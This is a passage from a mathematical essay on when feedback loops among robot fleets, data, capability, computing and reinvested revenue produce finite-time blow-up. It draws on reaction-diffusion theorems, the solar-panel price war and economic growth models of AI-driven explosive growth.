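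If improvements do become harder to find, the loop product needs the long-run exponent b/β from the previous section in place of b.

### Why a single exponent cannot settle the question

The loop can explode even if robot learning has steeply diminishing returns, because the blowup depends on how much production rises at the end of a full round. With b = 0.3, a company needs about ten times as much data to double capability. If only recent data count, doubling the fleet multiplies data by 1.74 and capability by 1.18. With c = 5, that small improvement in capability multiplies production by 2.3. Production grows by a larger factor than the fleet, so the percentage growth rate rises. With c = 2, the same improvement multiplies production by only 1.39, and the percentage growth rate falls.

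For the same reason, a strong response in orders does not guarantee runaway growth. Even if a 1% improvement in the robots raises orders by 5%, growth would be only polynomial if b were 0.2 instead of 0.3, because the product would be 0.8.

Johansen and Sornette found a similar interaction in an economic model with a fixed population, where technology grows in proportion to A^θ K^β (A is technology and K is capital). With capital held constant, technology blows up only if θ > 1. But output also adds to capital, and including this in the model changes the condition to θ + β > 1. With θ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, neither technology nor capital would cause a blowup alone, but together they do. The exponents add instead of multiplying because technology and capital each contribute directly to their own growth as well as to each other's.

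In the robot loop, the illustrative product must rise by a factor of about 2.08 to reach one. It would do so if c rose from 2 to 4.17, b from 0.3 to 0.625, or a from 0.8 to 1.67. Which exponent rises makes no difference to reaching the threshold, but it slightly affects the pace afterwards. Multiplying c by 2.5 gives m = 1.08, whereas multiplying a by 2.5 gives m = 1.125, although the product is 1.2 in both cases.

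A link with an exponent of zero, however, makes the whole product zero. If better robots stopped attracting any more orders, for example, c would be zero, and no amount of data could raise the product above zero. Someone who believes that a particular link will block the loop therefore needs to show more than diminishing returns. They need to show that the link's returns disappear or become small enough to bring the whole product below one.

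This form of the test applies to a single loop in which each quantity drives only the next. *Blow-up results for a reaction-diffusion system* (Yamauchi, 2006) gives the corresponding threshold when quantities also drive their own growth, as a fleet does if it helps build or pay for new robots. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for several loops together.

### The same pair of equations in mathematics

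Mathematicians usually write the pair as u′ = v^p and v′ = u^q, where the prime means growth per unit of time. For the robot loop, u is the fleet, v is the data, p is bc and q is a. Much of the research on this pair concerns heat. For instance, in a mixture of two combustible substances, the heat of each can speed up the burning of the other. Heat also spreads, so researchers add a diffusion term to each equation and ask whether this can prevent a blowup.

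Escobedo and Herrero (1991), in *Boundedness and blow up for a semilinear reaction-diffusion system*, showed when temperatures blow up in mixtures that fill an unlimited space. Their result holds for all positive exponents p and q, even when one is far below 1. If pq is at most 1, the temperatures stay finite at all times. If pq is above 1, the outcome depends on the number of dimensions, d. When (γ + 1)/(pq − 1) is at least d/2, with γ the larger of p and q, every solution blows up unless it starts from zero everywhere. When it is less than d/2, some solutions blow up and others last forever.

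Tréton (2023), in *Blow-up vs. global existence for a Fujita-type Heat exchanger system*, explains the second condition by comparing two rates. Without diffusion, each of the two components grows as the time left before blowup raised to a negative power, and the size of that power measures the strength of the growth. Without growth, heat that starts in a limited area thins out as time to the power −d/2, where d is the number of dimensions. It thins out faster in more dimensions because it has more directions in which to spread. Small amounts of heat can avoid blowup only if d/2 is larger than the sizes of both blowup powers.

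For the robot loop with c = 5, the larger blowup power is 12.5, so diffusion could prevent a blowup only in a space of more than 25 dimensions. On a flat surface, d/2 is 1, and the larger power always exceeds 1 when a is 1 or less and the product is above one. So even if robots and data spread across a country like heat, a product above one would still mean a blowup.

Recordings and robots don't spread like heat. A company can copy a recording to every site without leaving less of it where it started, and it sends robots to paying customers rather than evenly in all directions. The equations without diffusion are therefore the better model of a fleet. Song's result for a closed region, from which no heat can escape, is also closer to a fleet's situation. In such a region, pq above one is enough for a blowup whenever both temperatures start above some positive level everywhere.

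Multiplying the exponents makes sense only if each quantity drives the growth of the other. Tréton's own model has two populations that move between neighbouring habitats, and each can grow only from its own numbers. Movement links them, but the threshold depends on their separate growth exponents, not on the product. Two robot fleets that exchange machines would resemble this model, because moving robots between warehouses doesn't close a loop from fleet to data to production.

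The theorems of Escobedo and Herrero also assume that the constants in front of the power laws stay fixed. *Blow-up at space infinity for solutions of a system* (Cabral-García and Villa-Morales, 2019) lets them change over time and shows that the outcome with diffusion still depends on the starting values and on the corresponding pair of equations without diffusion. But a product above one no longer guarantees that this pair blows up. Take the loop with c = 5, which would blow up in 37 years, and suppose that the constants for data collection and robot production both fall by 10% a year. Over all future time, the loop then grows only as much as it would have in about nine and a half years with fixed constants. The fleet levels off at about 40 times its starting size, even though the loop product stays at 1.2 throughout.

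## Adding a fleet that helps to build or pay for more robots

In the base system the self-production exponent, n, is zero, so a company with ten thousand robots builds new ones no faster than a company with ten equally good ones. That stops being plausible once robots work in the factories that make them, or once their earnings pay for the next batch. With n above zero, the production equation becomes

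dN/dt = C^c N^n

Here n is the percentage by which production rises when the fleet grows by one percent and capability stays the same. Data and capability still follow dD/dt = N^a and C = D^b, with constants omitted.

### The shifted threshold

The derivation takes the same steps as before. Dividing the production equation by the data equation removes time:

dN/dD = D^(bc) N^(n − a)

Moving the fleet to one side and integrating gives a new conserved quantity:

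N^(1 + a − n)/(1 + a − n) − D^(1 + bc)/(1 + bc) = E

As long as n is below 1 + a, E matters less and less as the fleet grows, and D ends up rising as N^((1 + a − n)/(1 + bc)). Substituting that into the production equation gives dN/dt = kN^m again, now with

m = (n + bc + abc)/(1 + bc)

m − 1 = (abc + n − 1)/(1 + bc)

So the fleet blows up in finite time exactly when abc > 1 − n. A fleet that is 1% larger raises production by n percent directly, and by roughly another abc percent once the extra data have improved the robots. For the fleet to blow up, these two increases must total more than 1%. The two exponents add, as they did in Johansen and Sornette's model of technology and capital. If only recent data count, m is n + abc, and if capability also accumulates, abc must still exceed 1 − n.

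The table applies this to the illustrative loop, whose product is 0.48. Each fleet starts with 1,000 robots on its long-run path and takes two years to double.

| n | Loop product needed | m | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to 1,024,000 robots | Years to blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 1 | 0.675 | 25% longer | 67 | never |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.9% longer | 21 | never |
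| 0.6 | above 0.4 | 1.05 | 3.4% shorter | 17 | 59 |
| 1 | above 0 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 9.3 | 10.7 |

The loop just fails the condition for finite-time blow-up at n = 0.5 and meets it at n = 0.6. Anyone measuring n is unlikely to be able to tell these values apart, and after ten years the fleet with n = 0.6 is only about 40% larger. Raising n from 0 to 0.5 brings the millionth robot forward by 46 years, even though the loop still fails the condition.

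At n = 1, the fleet grows exponentially even if data do not improve the robots. Any lasting power-law gain from the fleet's data, however small, then causes a blowup in finite time. If b were 0.01 instead of 0.3, doubling the data would improve the robots by only 0.7%, but the solution would still reach infinity after about 185 years. The blowup requires the gain to come from the fleet's own data. If paid human operators supplied data at a steady rate instead, growth would be faster than exponential but the fleet would remain finite at every date.

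Economists have derived the same condition from models of economic growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines produce both goods and new technology. Output rises with the stock of machines to the power α. The growth rate of technology rises with machines to the power ξ and falls with existing technology to the power β, because ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1 − α) > β, or equivalently ξ/β > 1 − α. The ratio ξ/β is the long-run percentage gain in technology from one percent more machines, so it corresponds to the loop product, and α corresponds to n.

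### Robots in the robot factory

The exponent n depends partly on the share of production work that robots do and on how well robots can substitute for the other inputs. Economists often assume an intermediate degree of substitution, called Cobb-Douglas production, in which output rises with each input to the power of that input's share of costs. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If robots took over all of that labour while the buildings and machine tools stayed the same, n would be about 0.5, slightly below the 0.52 that the illustrative loop needs.

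If the robots also build the buildings and machine tools, all the inputs grow together and n is 1. Economists call this constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories make about twice as much. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that making a factory bigger adds much less today, because nobody can invest output in making more workers.

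The exponent n eventually drops if people must still do some indispensable tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which humans have to do one task in 20. The workers whom robots replace elsewhere can all move to those tasks, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of people. Until then n is close to 1, and afterwards it falls towards 0. Binder expects that engineers will have automated the last tasks by then. They may, but a modeller who sets n = 0.95 because robots do 95% of the work would miss the drop.

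This part of n is probably close to zero now. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robot arms already help to make other robots, but Denain and Rivière expect this feedback to matter only after a large number of capable robots are in service. They also estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or one for every 80 to 250 robots built in a year. A larger fleet could take over those jobs without raising output much, because the scarcest part is the precision gearing in the joints.

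### Reinvested revenue

Robots can also pay for robots. Suppose each one earns v a year after running costs, its owner spends a share s of that on new robots, and a new robot costs p. Then

dN/dt = (sv/p)N

and n is 1 for as long as earnings and costs per robot hold steady. With invented figures of $20,000 a year in earnings, half of it reinvested, and a cost of $50,000, the fleet grows at 20% a year and doubles about every three and a half years.

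The exponent alone doesn't determine how fast the fleet grows. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, and so pays for itself in six weeks. By contrast, a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* recalls a robot company whose hardware "worked totally fine". Six years later the company was much bigger but far from everywhere, partly because its margins were thin. Both cases could have n = 1, and the thin margins would only make the constant small.

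Earnings per robot may well fall as the fleet grows, because the best customers come first and competitors cut their prices. If each doubling of the fleet lowers earnings per robot by 13%, total earnings rise as N^0.8 and n is 0.8. The illustrative loop would still blow up, because it would then need a product of only 0.2. If each doubling halved earnings per robot, total earnings would not grow with the fleet, and n would be 0.

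### Experience curves

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve or Wright's law. A fall of 20% per doubling makes unit cost proportional to cumulative production to the power −0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that early studies suggested this figure, but adds that their examples were almost surely a biased sample. 20% is still a convenient figure to work with.

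If reinvested revenue drives production and the cost of a robot falls in this way, the same money buys N^0.32 times as many robots, and n rises from 1 to 1.32. This assumes that the fleet equals cumulative production, which is true only while nobody scraps a robot. With n above 1, the loop blows up even without data. If the first doubling takes two years, the blow-up comes ten years after that doubling starts. The illustrative data loop would raise m from 1.32 to 1.5 and shorten that time to just under seven years.

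All this assumes that production causes the fall in cost. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) points out that Wright's law is mathematically equivalent to a steady fall over time, as in Moore's law for computer chips, whenever cumulative production grows exponentially. A cost curve from such a period therefore fits both explanations. If robots instead get cheaper by a fixed percentage a year whatever the fleet does, the fleet's growth rate grows exponentially, so the fleet grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

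### Why solar panels did not blow up

Solar power has had both ingredients, a steep experience curve and manufacturers who reinvested in factories. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes it as a positive feedback loop in which lower costs raise demand and higher production lowers costs. The loop's strength is the product of the two responses. Suppose the price falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity N, and yearly sales rise by ε percent for each one percent fall in price. New capacity per year then grows as N^(0.32ε), so a blowup requires ε above about 3.1.

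Recent growth has not followed that pattern. World solar capacity rose from 2.3 terawatts in 2024 to nearly 3 in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026). At that growth rate, capacity doubles in about 2.6 years. BloombergNEF forecast 649 gigawatts of new panels for 2026, slightly fewer than in 2025 and the first fall in records going back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*. If installations stayed at that level, the next doubling would take about four and a half years. In China, new installations fell by 66% in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's new solar build-out plunges* (2026).

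Solar module prices in China, meanwhile, fell by more than 60% from their 2023 level, and manufacturers' cumulative losses came close to $5 billion, according to IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026). Manufacturing experience can explain only a little of that fall. If prices drop 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a 60% drop would take about four doublings, or a 17-fold rise. Most of the fall came from a price war. In 2025 the world's factories could make 1,315 gigawatts of modules but shipped 643, according to Enerdata's *The new Global Reality for PV Module Manufacturers* (2026).

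The reinvestment exponent of 1 depends on prices holding, and they did not. Data Canvas' *China's solar panel industry is losing money* reports that China exported a record 248 gigawatts of panels in 2025, but overcapacity halved its export revenue and pushed its four biggest makers into losses. Profits had not paid for all those factories, either. CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* traces much of the excess to local governments, which offered land, tax breaks and cheap finance after China's 2020 climate pledge. Such support can multiply an industry's capacity without any feedback from sales.

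Demand for solar panels also depends on a solar farm's other costs, such as land, labour and a grid connection, and on the market price of electricity at noon. Caixin Global reports that Wang Bohua of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association attributed China's 2026 drop partly to lower project profitability, which curbed investment. Policy changes in China and the United States also cut demand, so one bad year is a poor measure of ε, and BloombergNEF expects growth to resume. Still, a robot maker with many competitors should expect much the same. Its experience curve will add to n only if it keeps the savings and spends them on more robots, or if customers respond very strongly to lower prices.

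A report for Open Philanthropy on explosive economic growth lists the objection that no subsector of the economy shows any sign of such growth. Solar power is a good example for that objection, but unlike a solar panel, a sufficiently capable robot could mine the materials for a copy of itself and assemble it.

### The industrial explosion

Forethought's note considers what would follow if robots could build more robots, and describes the transition in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, using cameras and microphones to monitor the work and give advice. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office staff moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a gain of about tenfold. This gain happens only once, so it raises the constant in the production equation without changing n. In the second stage, robots do all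 the physical work, including building the factories and robots that expand the fleet. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things faster, much as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about one year for fully autonomous factories using today's physical technology. One of its two methods starts from US manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half of its physical capital. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which skilled AI management might shorten by a factor of two to four.

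The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost roughly $100,000 and worked day and night at the level of a good worker would do about $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. However, today's price covers only a small share of the cost of a factory that lasts for perhaps ten years. A fleet that doubles every year needs new factories just as fast and has to pay for them within the year. Including this cost raises the estimate to one or two years, and replacing human engineers with cheap AI labour lowers it again to about one. The note is rough by its own account, and its appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years".

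Up to this point the growth is exponential, with n = 1, but experience curves make it accelerate beyond that. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the cost of a robot halves and the growth rate doubles. That adds between 0.2 and 1 to n. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation then reaches infinity in two to eight years, even without a data effect. Forethought assumes that physical limits would constrain growth once doublings took days or weeks, on the grounds that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

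Forethought also expects this to start later and run more slowly than a feedback loop in AI software. Physical tasks are harder to automate because data on them cost more to collect, factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train, and robot technology improves more slowly. Forethought estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

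The experience exponent is the least certain of these numbers. Forethought says it has no trustworthy data for robots. The one robot figure in its table, which has cost halving with every doubling of cumulative production, comes from an investment firm that did not publish the raw data. The lesson from solar panels applies only in part, because if a robot takes half as many machine-hours to build, an automated factory can build twice as many whatever the market price, provided its owners still want more robots.

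Binder has since checked the one-year figure in much more detail, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With robots and computer chips in place of workers, no new technology and nearly everything reinvested, physical output could double about once a year. If owners reinvested half of output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and makes too many consumer goods for this, so Binder expects its first doubling to take several years. In the longer calculation, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder grants that slow growth may be the right forecast if full automation never arrives, and calls that "a claim about technology rather than economics". The tables are good evidence for the size of the constant once n is 1, but not for whether n will reach 1.

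### Increasing returns to accumulable inputs

Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar argument for the whole economy in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by investing output. Machines are accumulable and human workers are not, but AI systems that could replace workers would be.

Suppose that all inputs can be accumulated and grow in step, with common size K, and that output rises as K^d. If a fixed share of output goes into new inputs, then dK/dt is proportional to K^d, and K blows up in finite time when d is above 1. Economists call d above 1 increasing returns to scale. Copying every factory, machine and worker should about double output, which gives d of about 1. Ideas can raise d above 1, because both copies of a factory can use the same design.

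Ideas also get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a long-run return to research, r, of about 0.32 from a study of US productivity by Bloom and colleagues. This means that 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. They prove that growth is hyperbolic when r + d > 1, which is the robot condition abc > 1 − n with r in place of abc and d in place of n. With r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68, which leaves a wide margin.

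The same sum may explain why the present economy doesn't blow up. Elsewhere, the paper gives labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. If only capital can be accumulated, r + d is 0.62, and it rises to 1.32 if labour can be accumulated too. But the estimate of r comes from human researchers in one country, and nobody knows whether it would hold for an economy run by machines.

Their second argument does not depend on new ideas. With constant returns, if a machine worker costs about $15,000 and society invests at least 20% of its output, the economy grows by more than 30% a year, which is their definition of explosive growth. This growth is exponential. The $15,000 covers only computing, not robot bodies, which could be a large omission for physical work.

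They then weigh nine objections and give each a rough probability of preventing explosive growth. They rate five as unlikely to do so (10–33%): regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, difficulty in making AI systems behave as intended, and official statistics that fail to record the growth. They rate the other four as very unlikely to do so (1–10%): research proving harder than expected, people preferring goods made by people, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

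Scarce inputs directly affect the threshold, because an input that nobody can accumulate lowers d. Erdil and Besiroglu first estimate a 40% chance that a new bottleneck would arrive before growth sped up tenfold, based on how often new bottlenecks have appeared in economic history. They then lower this estimate because measured returns to labour and capital together are well above 0.68.

The objection that automation may be slow applies most strongly to robots. General-purpose robotics may be so difficult that the gains arrive over many decades, and gains of four orders of magnitude over 80 years would not count as explosive. They reply that a delay of 30 to 40 years is about the longest they find plausible. They also argue that the last tasks to be automated are worth the most, because automating each one removes a bottleneck for all the others, so even steady automation would bring most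 of the growth near the end. On regulation, they note that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s, but smugglers had made the bans futile by the 1840s.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33–66%, if AI can do nearly all work. If the nine objections were independent, taking the middle of each range would give only about a 24% chance that all of them fail. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections succeed or fail together, since AI capable enough to get around one bottleneck could probably get around others. This seems reasonable, but it means that their estimate depends more on a judgement about how powerful AI will be than on the growth equations. The estimate is also for growth of 30% a year, which a fleet with n = 1 could reach without blowing up in finite time.

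## Testing several feedback loops together

A fleet that collects data and also helps to build robots has two feedback loops, and their strengths add because both end in robot production. Many fleets would have more loops. Robots might build the computing centres that train their successors, or raise the output of a whole economy, which then spends more on robots and research. Some of these loops share steps and some don't, so it is easy to miss one or count one twice. Davidson and colleagues derived a general test for several loops together in their 2026 paper on automated AI research, whose simulation reached a singularity within six years. They apply the test to software, computer chips and economic output, but the mathematics works for any quantities linked by power laws.

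### The feedback matrix

The test looks at every quantity that accumulates, such as the fleet, the data and (if research builds it up) capability. Suppose a quantity X depends on another quantity Y in this way:

percentage growth rate of X = k × Y^λ / X^β

Here λ measures how strongly Y drives X, and β measures how strongly X reduces its own growth rate. If several quantities drive X, each has its own factor and λ. In the base system β is 1, because doubling the fleet halves the percentage growth from a given yearly output of robots. If existing robots raise production in proportion to the fleet size raised to the power n, β for the fleet falls to 1 − n.

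The feedback matrix is a table of the ratios λ/β, with a row for each quantity that grows and a column for each quantity that drives it. The entry in row X and column Y is the long-run percentage rise in X from a 1% rise in Y. When Y rises by 1%, the growth rate of X rises by λ percent, and X has to become λ/β percent larger before its growth rate returns to the old value. The ratio b/β used earlier for research that gets harder is one of these entries. With self-production, the entry for capability's effect on the fleet becomes c/(1 − n).

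Cunningham and colleagues use a version of the matrix that lists each quantity's effect on itself as a separate entry instead of dividing by β. The two matrices contain different numbers, but a system falls on the same side of the threshold in both as long as no entry is negative.

To find the combined effect of everything in the table, we can start with a 1% rise in one quantity and multiply by the matrix, which gives the percentage rise in everything that quantity drives directly. Multiplying again gives the rises one step further along. Over many steps, the changes grow or shrink by an average factor per step equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue, usually written ρ.

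### Three cases

Proposition 1 in Davidson and colleagues' paper shows how the outcome depends on ρ when nothing outside the system is growing. We leave aside scrapped robots and outdated data for now. If ρ is below one, percentage growth rates fall towards zero. If ρ is exactly one, growth is exponential. If ρ is above one, the quantities reach infinity in finite time.

The reason is easiest to see with a single quantity that drives itself. The matrix then has one entry, M, and the growth rate g changes according to

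dg/dt = β(M − 1)g²

So 1/g changes by a constant amount each year. Suppose growth starts at 10% a year, so that 1/g is 10 years, and β(M − 1) is 0.2. Then 1/g falls by 0.2 every year and reaches zero after 50 years, when the growth rate becomes infinite. If M is below one, 1/g rises steadily, so the growth rate falls roughly as 1/t, as it does in polynomial growth.

With several quantities, each growth rate obeys

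dg/dt = βg(G − g)

where G is the growth that its drivers pass on to it, found by multiplying each driver's growth rate by the matrix entry and adding up. A quantity accelerates when G exceeds its own growth rate.

If every quantity affects every other one, directly or through a chain, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a set of positive reference rates, one for each quantity, that the matrix multiplies by exactly ρ. For the quantity growing slowest relative to its reference rate, every driver is growing at least as fast relative to its own. G is therefore at least ρg for that quantity, and dg/dt is at least β(ρ − 1)g². If ρ is above one, even this quantity's growth rate reaches infinity in finite time. If ρ is below one, the same argument applied to the fastest quantity shows that its growth rate falls at least as quickly as 1/t. If ρ is exactly one, the slowest relative growth rate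 can't fall and the fastest can't rise, so every growth rate stays between fixed positive limits.

A single loop gives the product condition again. With the illustrative exponents (a = 0.8, b = 0.3, c = 2) and capability as a stock, a 1% larger fleet leads to 0.8% more data, then 0.24% more capability, then a 0.48% larger fleet. The three steps multiply the change by 0.48, so ρ, the average factor per step, is the cube root, 0.78. If capability follows from data immediately, there are only two steps and ρ is the square root, 0.69. If only recent data count, there is one step and ρ is 0.48. In all these versions ρ exceeds one exactly when abc does. Otherwise the size of ρ means little, and its values are not comparable between models with different numbers of stocks.

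### A data loop and a computing loop

Suppose the robots also build computing centres, and more computing power makes research on capability more productive. With H for computing power, and the constants left out, the equations are

dD/dt = N^0.8

dH/dt = N

dC/dt = D^0.3 H^0.3

dN/dt = C^2

The data loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.48, and the computing loop 1 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Every β is 1 here, so the feedback matrix contains the exponents themselves.

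| Driven quantity | Fleet | Data | Computing | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Data | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A 1% larger fleet leads to 0.8% more data and 1% more computing power. The extra data raises capability by 0.24% and the extra computing power by 0.3%, and the combined 0.54% raises the fleet by 1.08%. The strengths of the two loops therefore add up to 1.08, and ρ is the cube root of that, about 1.026. Because ρ is above 1, the two loops together blow up, although neither would alone.

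The next table applies this to a fleet of 1,000 robots that is already on its long-run path and takes two years to double. When a loop is switched off, its quantity stays constant.

| Loops running | Strength | Each doubling compared with the last | Years to 1,024,000 robots | Years to blowup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0.48 | 11% longer | 33 | never |
| Computing only | 0.6 | 8% longer | 29 | never |
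| Both | 1.08 | 1.3% shorter | 19 | about 150 |

With the second loop, the millionth robot arrives 14 years earlier, which again matters more than the distant blowup. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also note that an explosive economy close to the threshold could take many decades to diverge.

### When loop strengths add

Adding the strengths gives the right threshold when every pair of loops shares at least one quantity. In the example, both loops pass through capability and the fleet.

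The strengths of feedback loops don't add when the loops don't affect each other. For example, if a fleet of warehouse robots has a loop strength of 0.48 and a fleet of farm robots has a loop strength of 0.6, the two strengths sum to 1.08. But if the fleets share no data, factories or customers, a 1% rise in one has no effect on the other, so neither blows up.

A partial connection gives a result in between. Suppose 1% more warehouse robots raises production of farm robots by x percent, and 1% more farm robots raises production of warehouse robots by y percent. If only recent data counts, the pair blows up when xy exceeds (1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.6), or 0.208. If the two effects are equally strong, each needs to be about 0.46. Computing the eigenvalue covers all these cases, so there is no need to list the loops.

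Two equally large robot companies that pool their recordings do not gain a second data loop, even though each now learns from the other's fleet. If one company records 1% more, the pool grows by only 0.5%. Each company's effect on itself is therefore halved, but its effect on the other makes up the difference, so the combined strength is still 0.48. Pooling immediately gives both companies better robots, which raises the constant in their growth equations but does not change the threshold.

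A similar error is possible in the example with computing centres. Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the effect of one input while the others stay fixed. Studies of robot learning often train larger models as they add data, so part of a measured b may be the effect of computing power. Using that b and adding a separate computing loop would count the same improvement twice. The sum of 1.08 is so close to 1 that even a small error of this kind could change the conclusion.

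Data and capital explode only together in Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation, as technology and capital can in Johansen and Sornette's. Farboodi and colleagues explain their result with a simplified economy in which output Y is productivity A times capital K and people save a share s of output. Leaving out wear on the machines,

dY/dt ≥ sAY

If productivity stays constant, this is exponential growth. If data make productivity rise as Y^ω, growth is at least as fast as Y^(1 + ω), and output reaches infinity in finite time for any ω above zero. Any positive ω is enough because capital alone already puts the exponent at the threshold of 1, as in the self-building fleet with n = 1.

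### Growth below the threshold

A loop below the threshold eventually slows down if it has to live off its own growth. With money coming in from outside, it can speed growth up a great deal and keep it there. Suppose robot production is proportional to outside investment I as well as to C^c, and that I grows at a steady rate. In the long run the fleet's growth rate is

growth rate of fleet = growth rate of I / (1 − abc)

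To see why, let investment grow by 5% a year in a loop with a product of 0.5. The investment adds 5 percentage points to fleet growth. The extra robots bring in data and improve capability, which adds another 2.5 points, then 1.25, and so on. The total is 5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 10% a year, which is double the growth rate of investment. The illustrative product of 0.48 multiplies the rate by about 1.9, and a product of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, to a continuous rate of 50% a year.

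Each additional loop matters more when others are already running. Alone, a loop of strength 0.48 multiplies growth by 1.9, and a loop of strength 0.3 multiplies it by 1.4. If the two loops are connected, their strengths add to 0.78 and together they multiply growth by 4.5, well above the 2.7 that comes from multiplying their separate effects. At a combined strength of exactly one, the formula gives no finite multiplier. The percentage growth rate then keeps rising as long as investment grows, but the fleet stays finite at every date.

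The large multipliers take a long time to arrive. If only recent data count, and a fleet with a product of 0.9 starts growing at the same 5% a year as investment, its growth rate takes about 44 years to reach 25%, half its long-run level. The adjustment is faster when investment grows faster. With investment growing at 30% a year, the fleet would reach half its long-run rate in about seven years.

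This makes steady exponential growth hard to interpret. A fleet growing at 50% a year might have no data loop and investors who put in 50% more each year, or a loop of 0.9 and investors who put in 5% more. Either way, the fleet stops growing exponentially when investment stops growing. AI companies probably depend on growing investment too. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment, rather than current revenue, pays for most of their spending. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that would speed up even if labour, computing power and every other outside input stayed constant.

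### The calibration to AI research

Davidson and colleagues fill in their matrix for an economy in which AI systems do some of the work, including some of the research. They use long-run returns to research of about 1 for software, 5 for computer hardware and 0.32 for general productivity. So 1% more research effort eventually makes software about 1% more efficient and chips 5% better for their price. The 0.32 estimate comes from US productivity data, and Erdil and Besiroglu also used it.

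If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13%. A rough hand calculation reproduces this figure. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks, and the number of AI workers (running copies of a system, each doing the work of one person) rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f percent in every sector. In the long run, software improves by f percent and hardware by 5f percent. Output rises by about f percent from the extra workers and another 0.5f percent from higher productivity, once people have built the ordinary capital to go with them.

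The number of AI workers the economy can run depends on how much it spends on chips, how good the chips are and how efficient the software is. This number therefore rises by 1.5f + 5f + f, or 7.5f percent, which exceeds the original 1% when f is above about 13%.

Two-thirds of the total comes from hardware, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of 5 for the return to hardware research. If that return were only 2, the total would be 4.5f and the threshold would be 22%. The estimate comes from decades when chips improved very quickly, which may not be a good guide to the next few.

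The model also assumes that tasks only humans can do never hold back the rest. This assumption matters a great deal, and a later section discusses it. According to the paper, automating new tasks fast enough could offset such bottlenecks.

The column adds that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, through the same multiplier. As automation approached 13%, another five percentage points, the growth rate would rise without limit.

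In the paper's simulations, automating 15% of tasks everywhere leads to a singularity after 16 years, and automating 20% leads to one after 9 years. The six-year result comes from fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere. In the rough sum above, full automation of software research contributes a strength of 1, which is the threshold, and the 5% in other sectors adds about 0.33.

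That total of 1.33 is lower than the 1.5 for 20% automation everywhere, yet the singularity comes three years sooner, because the date depends on how fast each quantity is growing at the start as well as on the strength of the feedback. The faster initial growth in this case probably comes from software, since the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012.

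Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the software loop differently and estimate that its strength was below one in recent years. They assume a return to research of 1 and an elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency of 6.5. With these values, the loop sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. That implies a loop strength of about 0.56, which would slightly more than double the growth from outside inputs.

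But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also leave out the economic loops, which they expect to be slower. With those loops included, their condition becomes a sum of three parts: better algorithms leading to further algorithms, revenue paying for training computers and data, and revenue paying for experiments and AI researchers. This version requires five more elasticities, some of which nobody has measured well.

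The response of economic output to AI capability is the weakest of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect capabilities to explode but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline, because they expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags".

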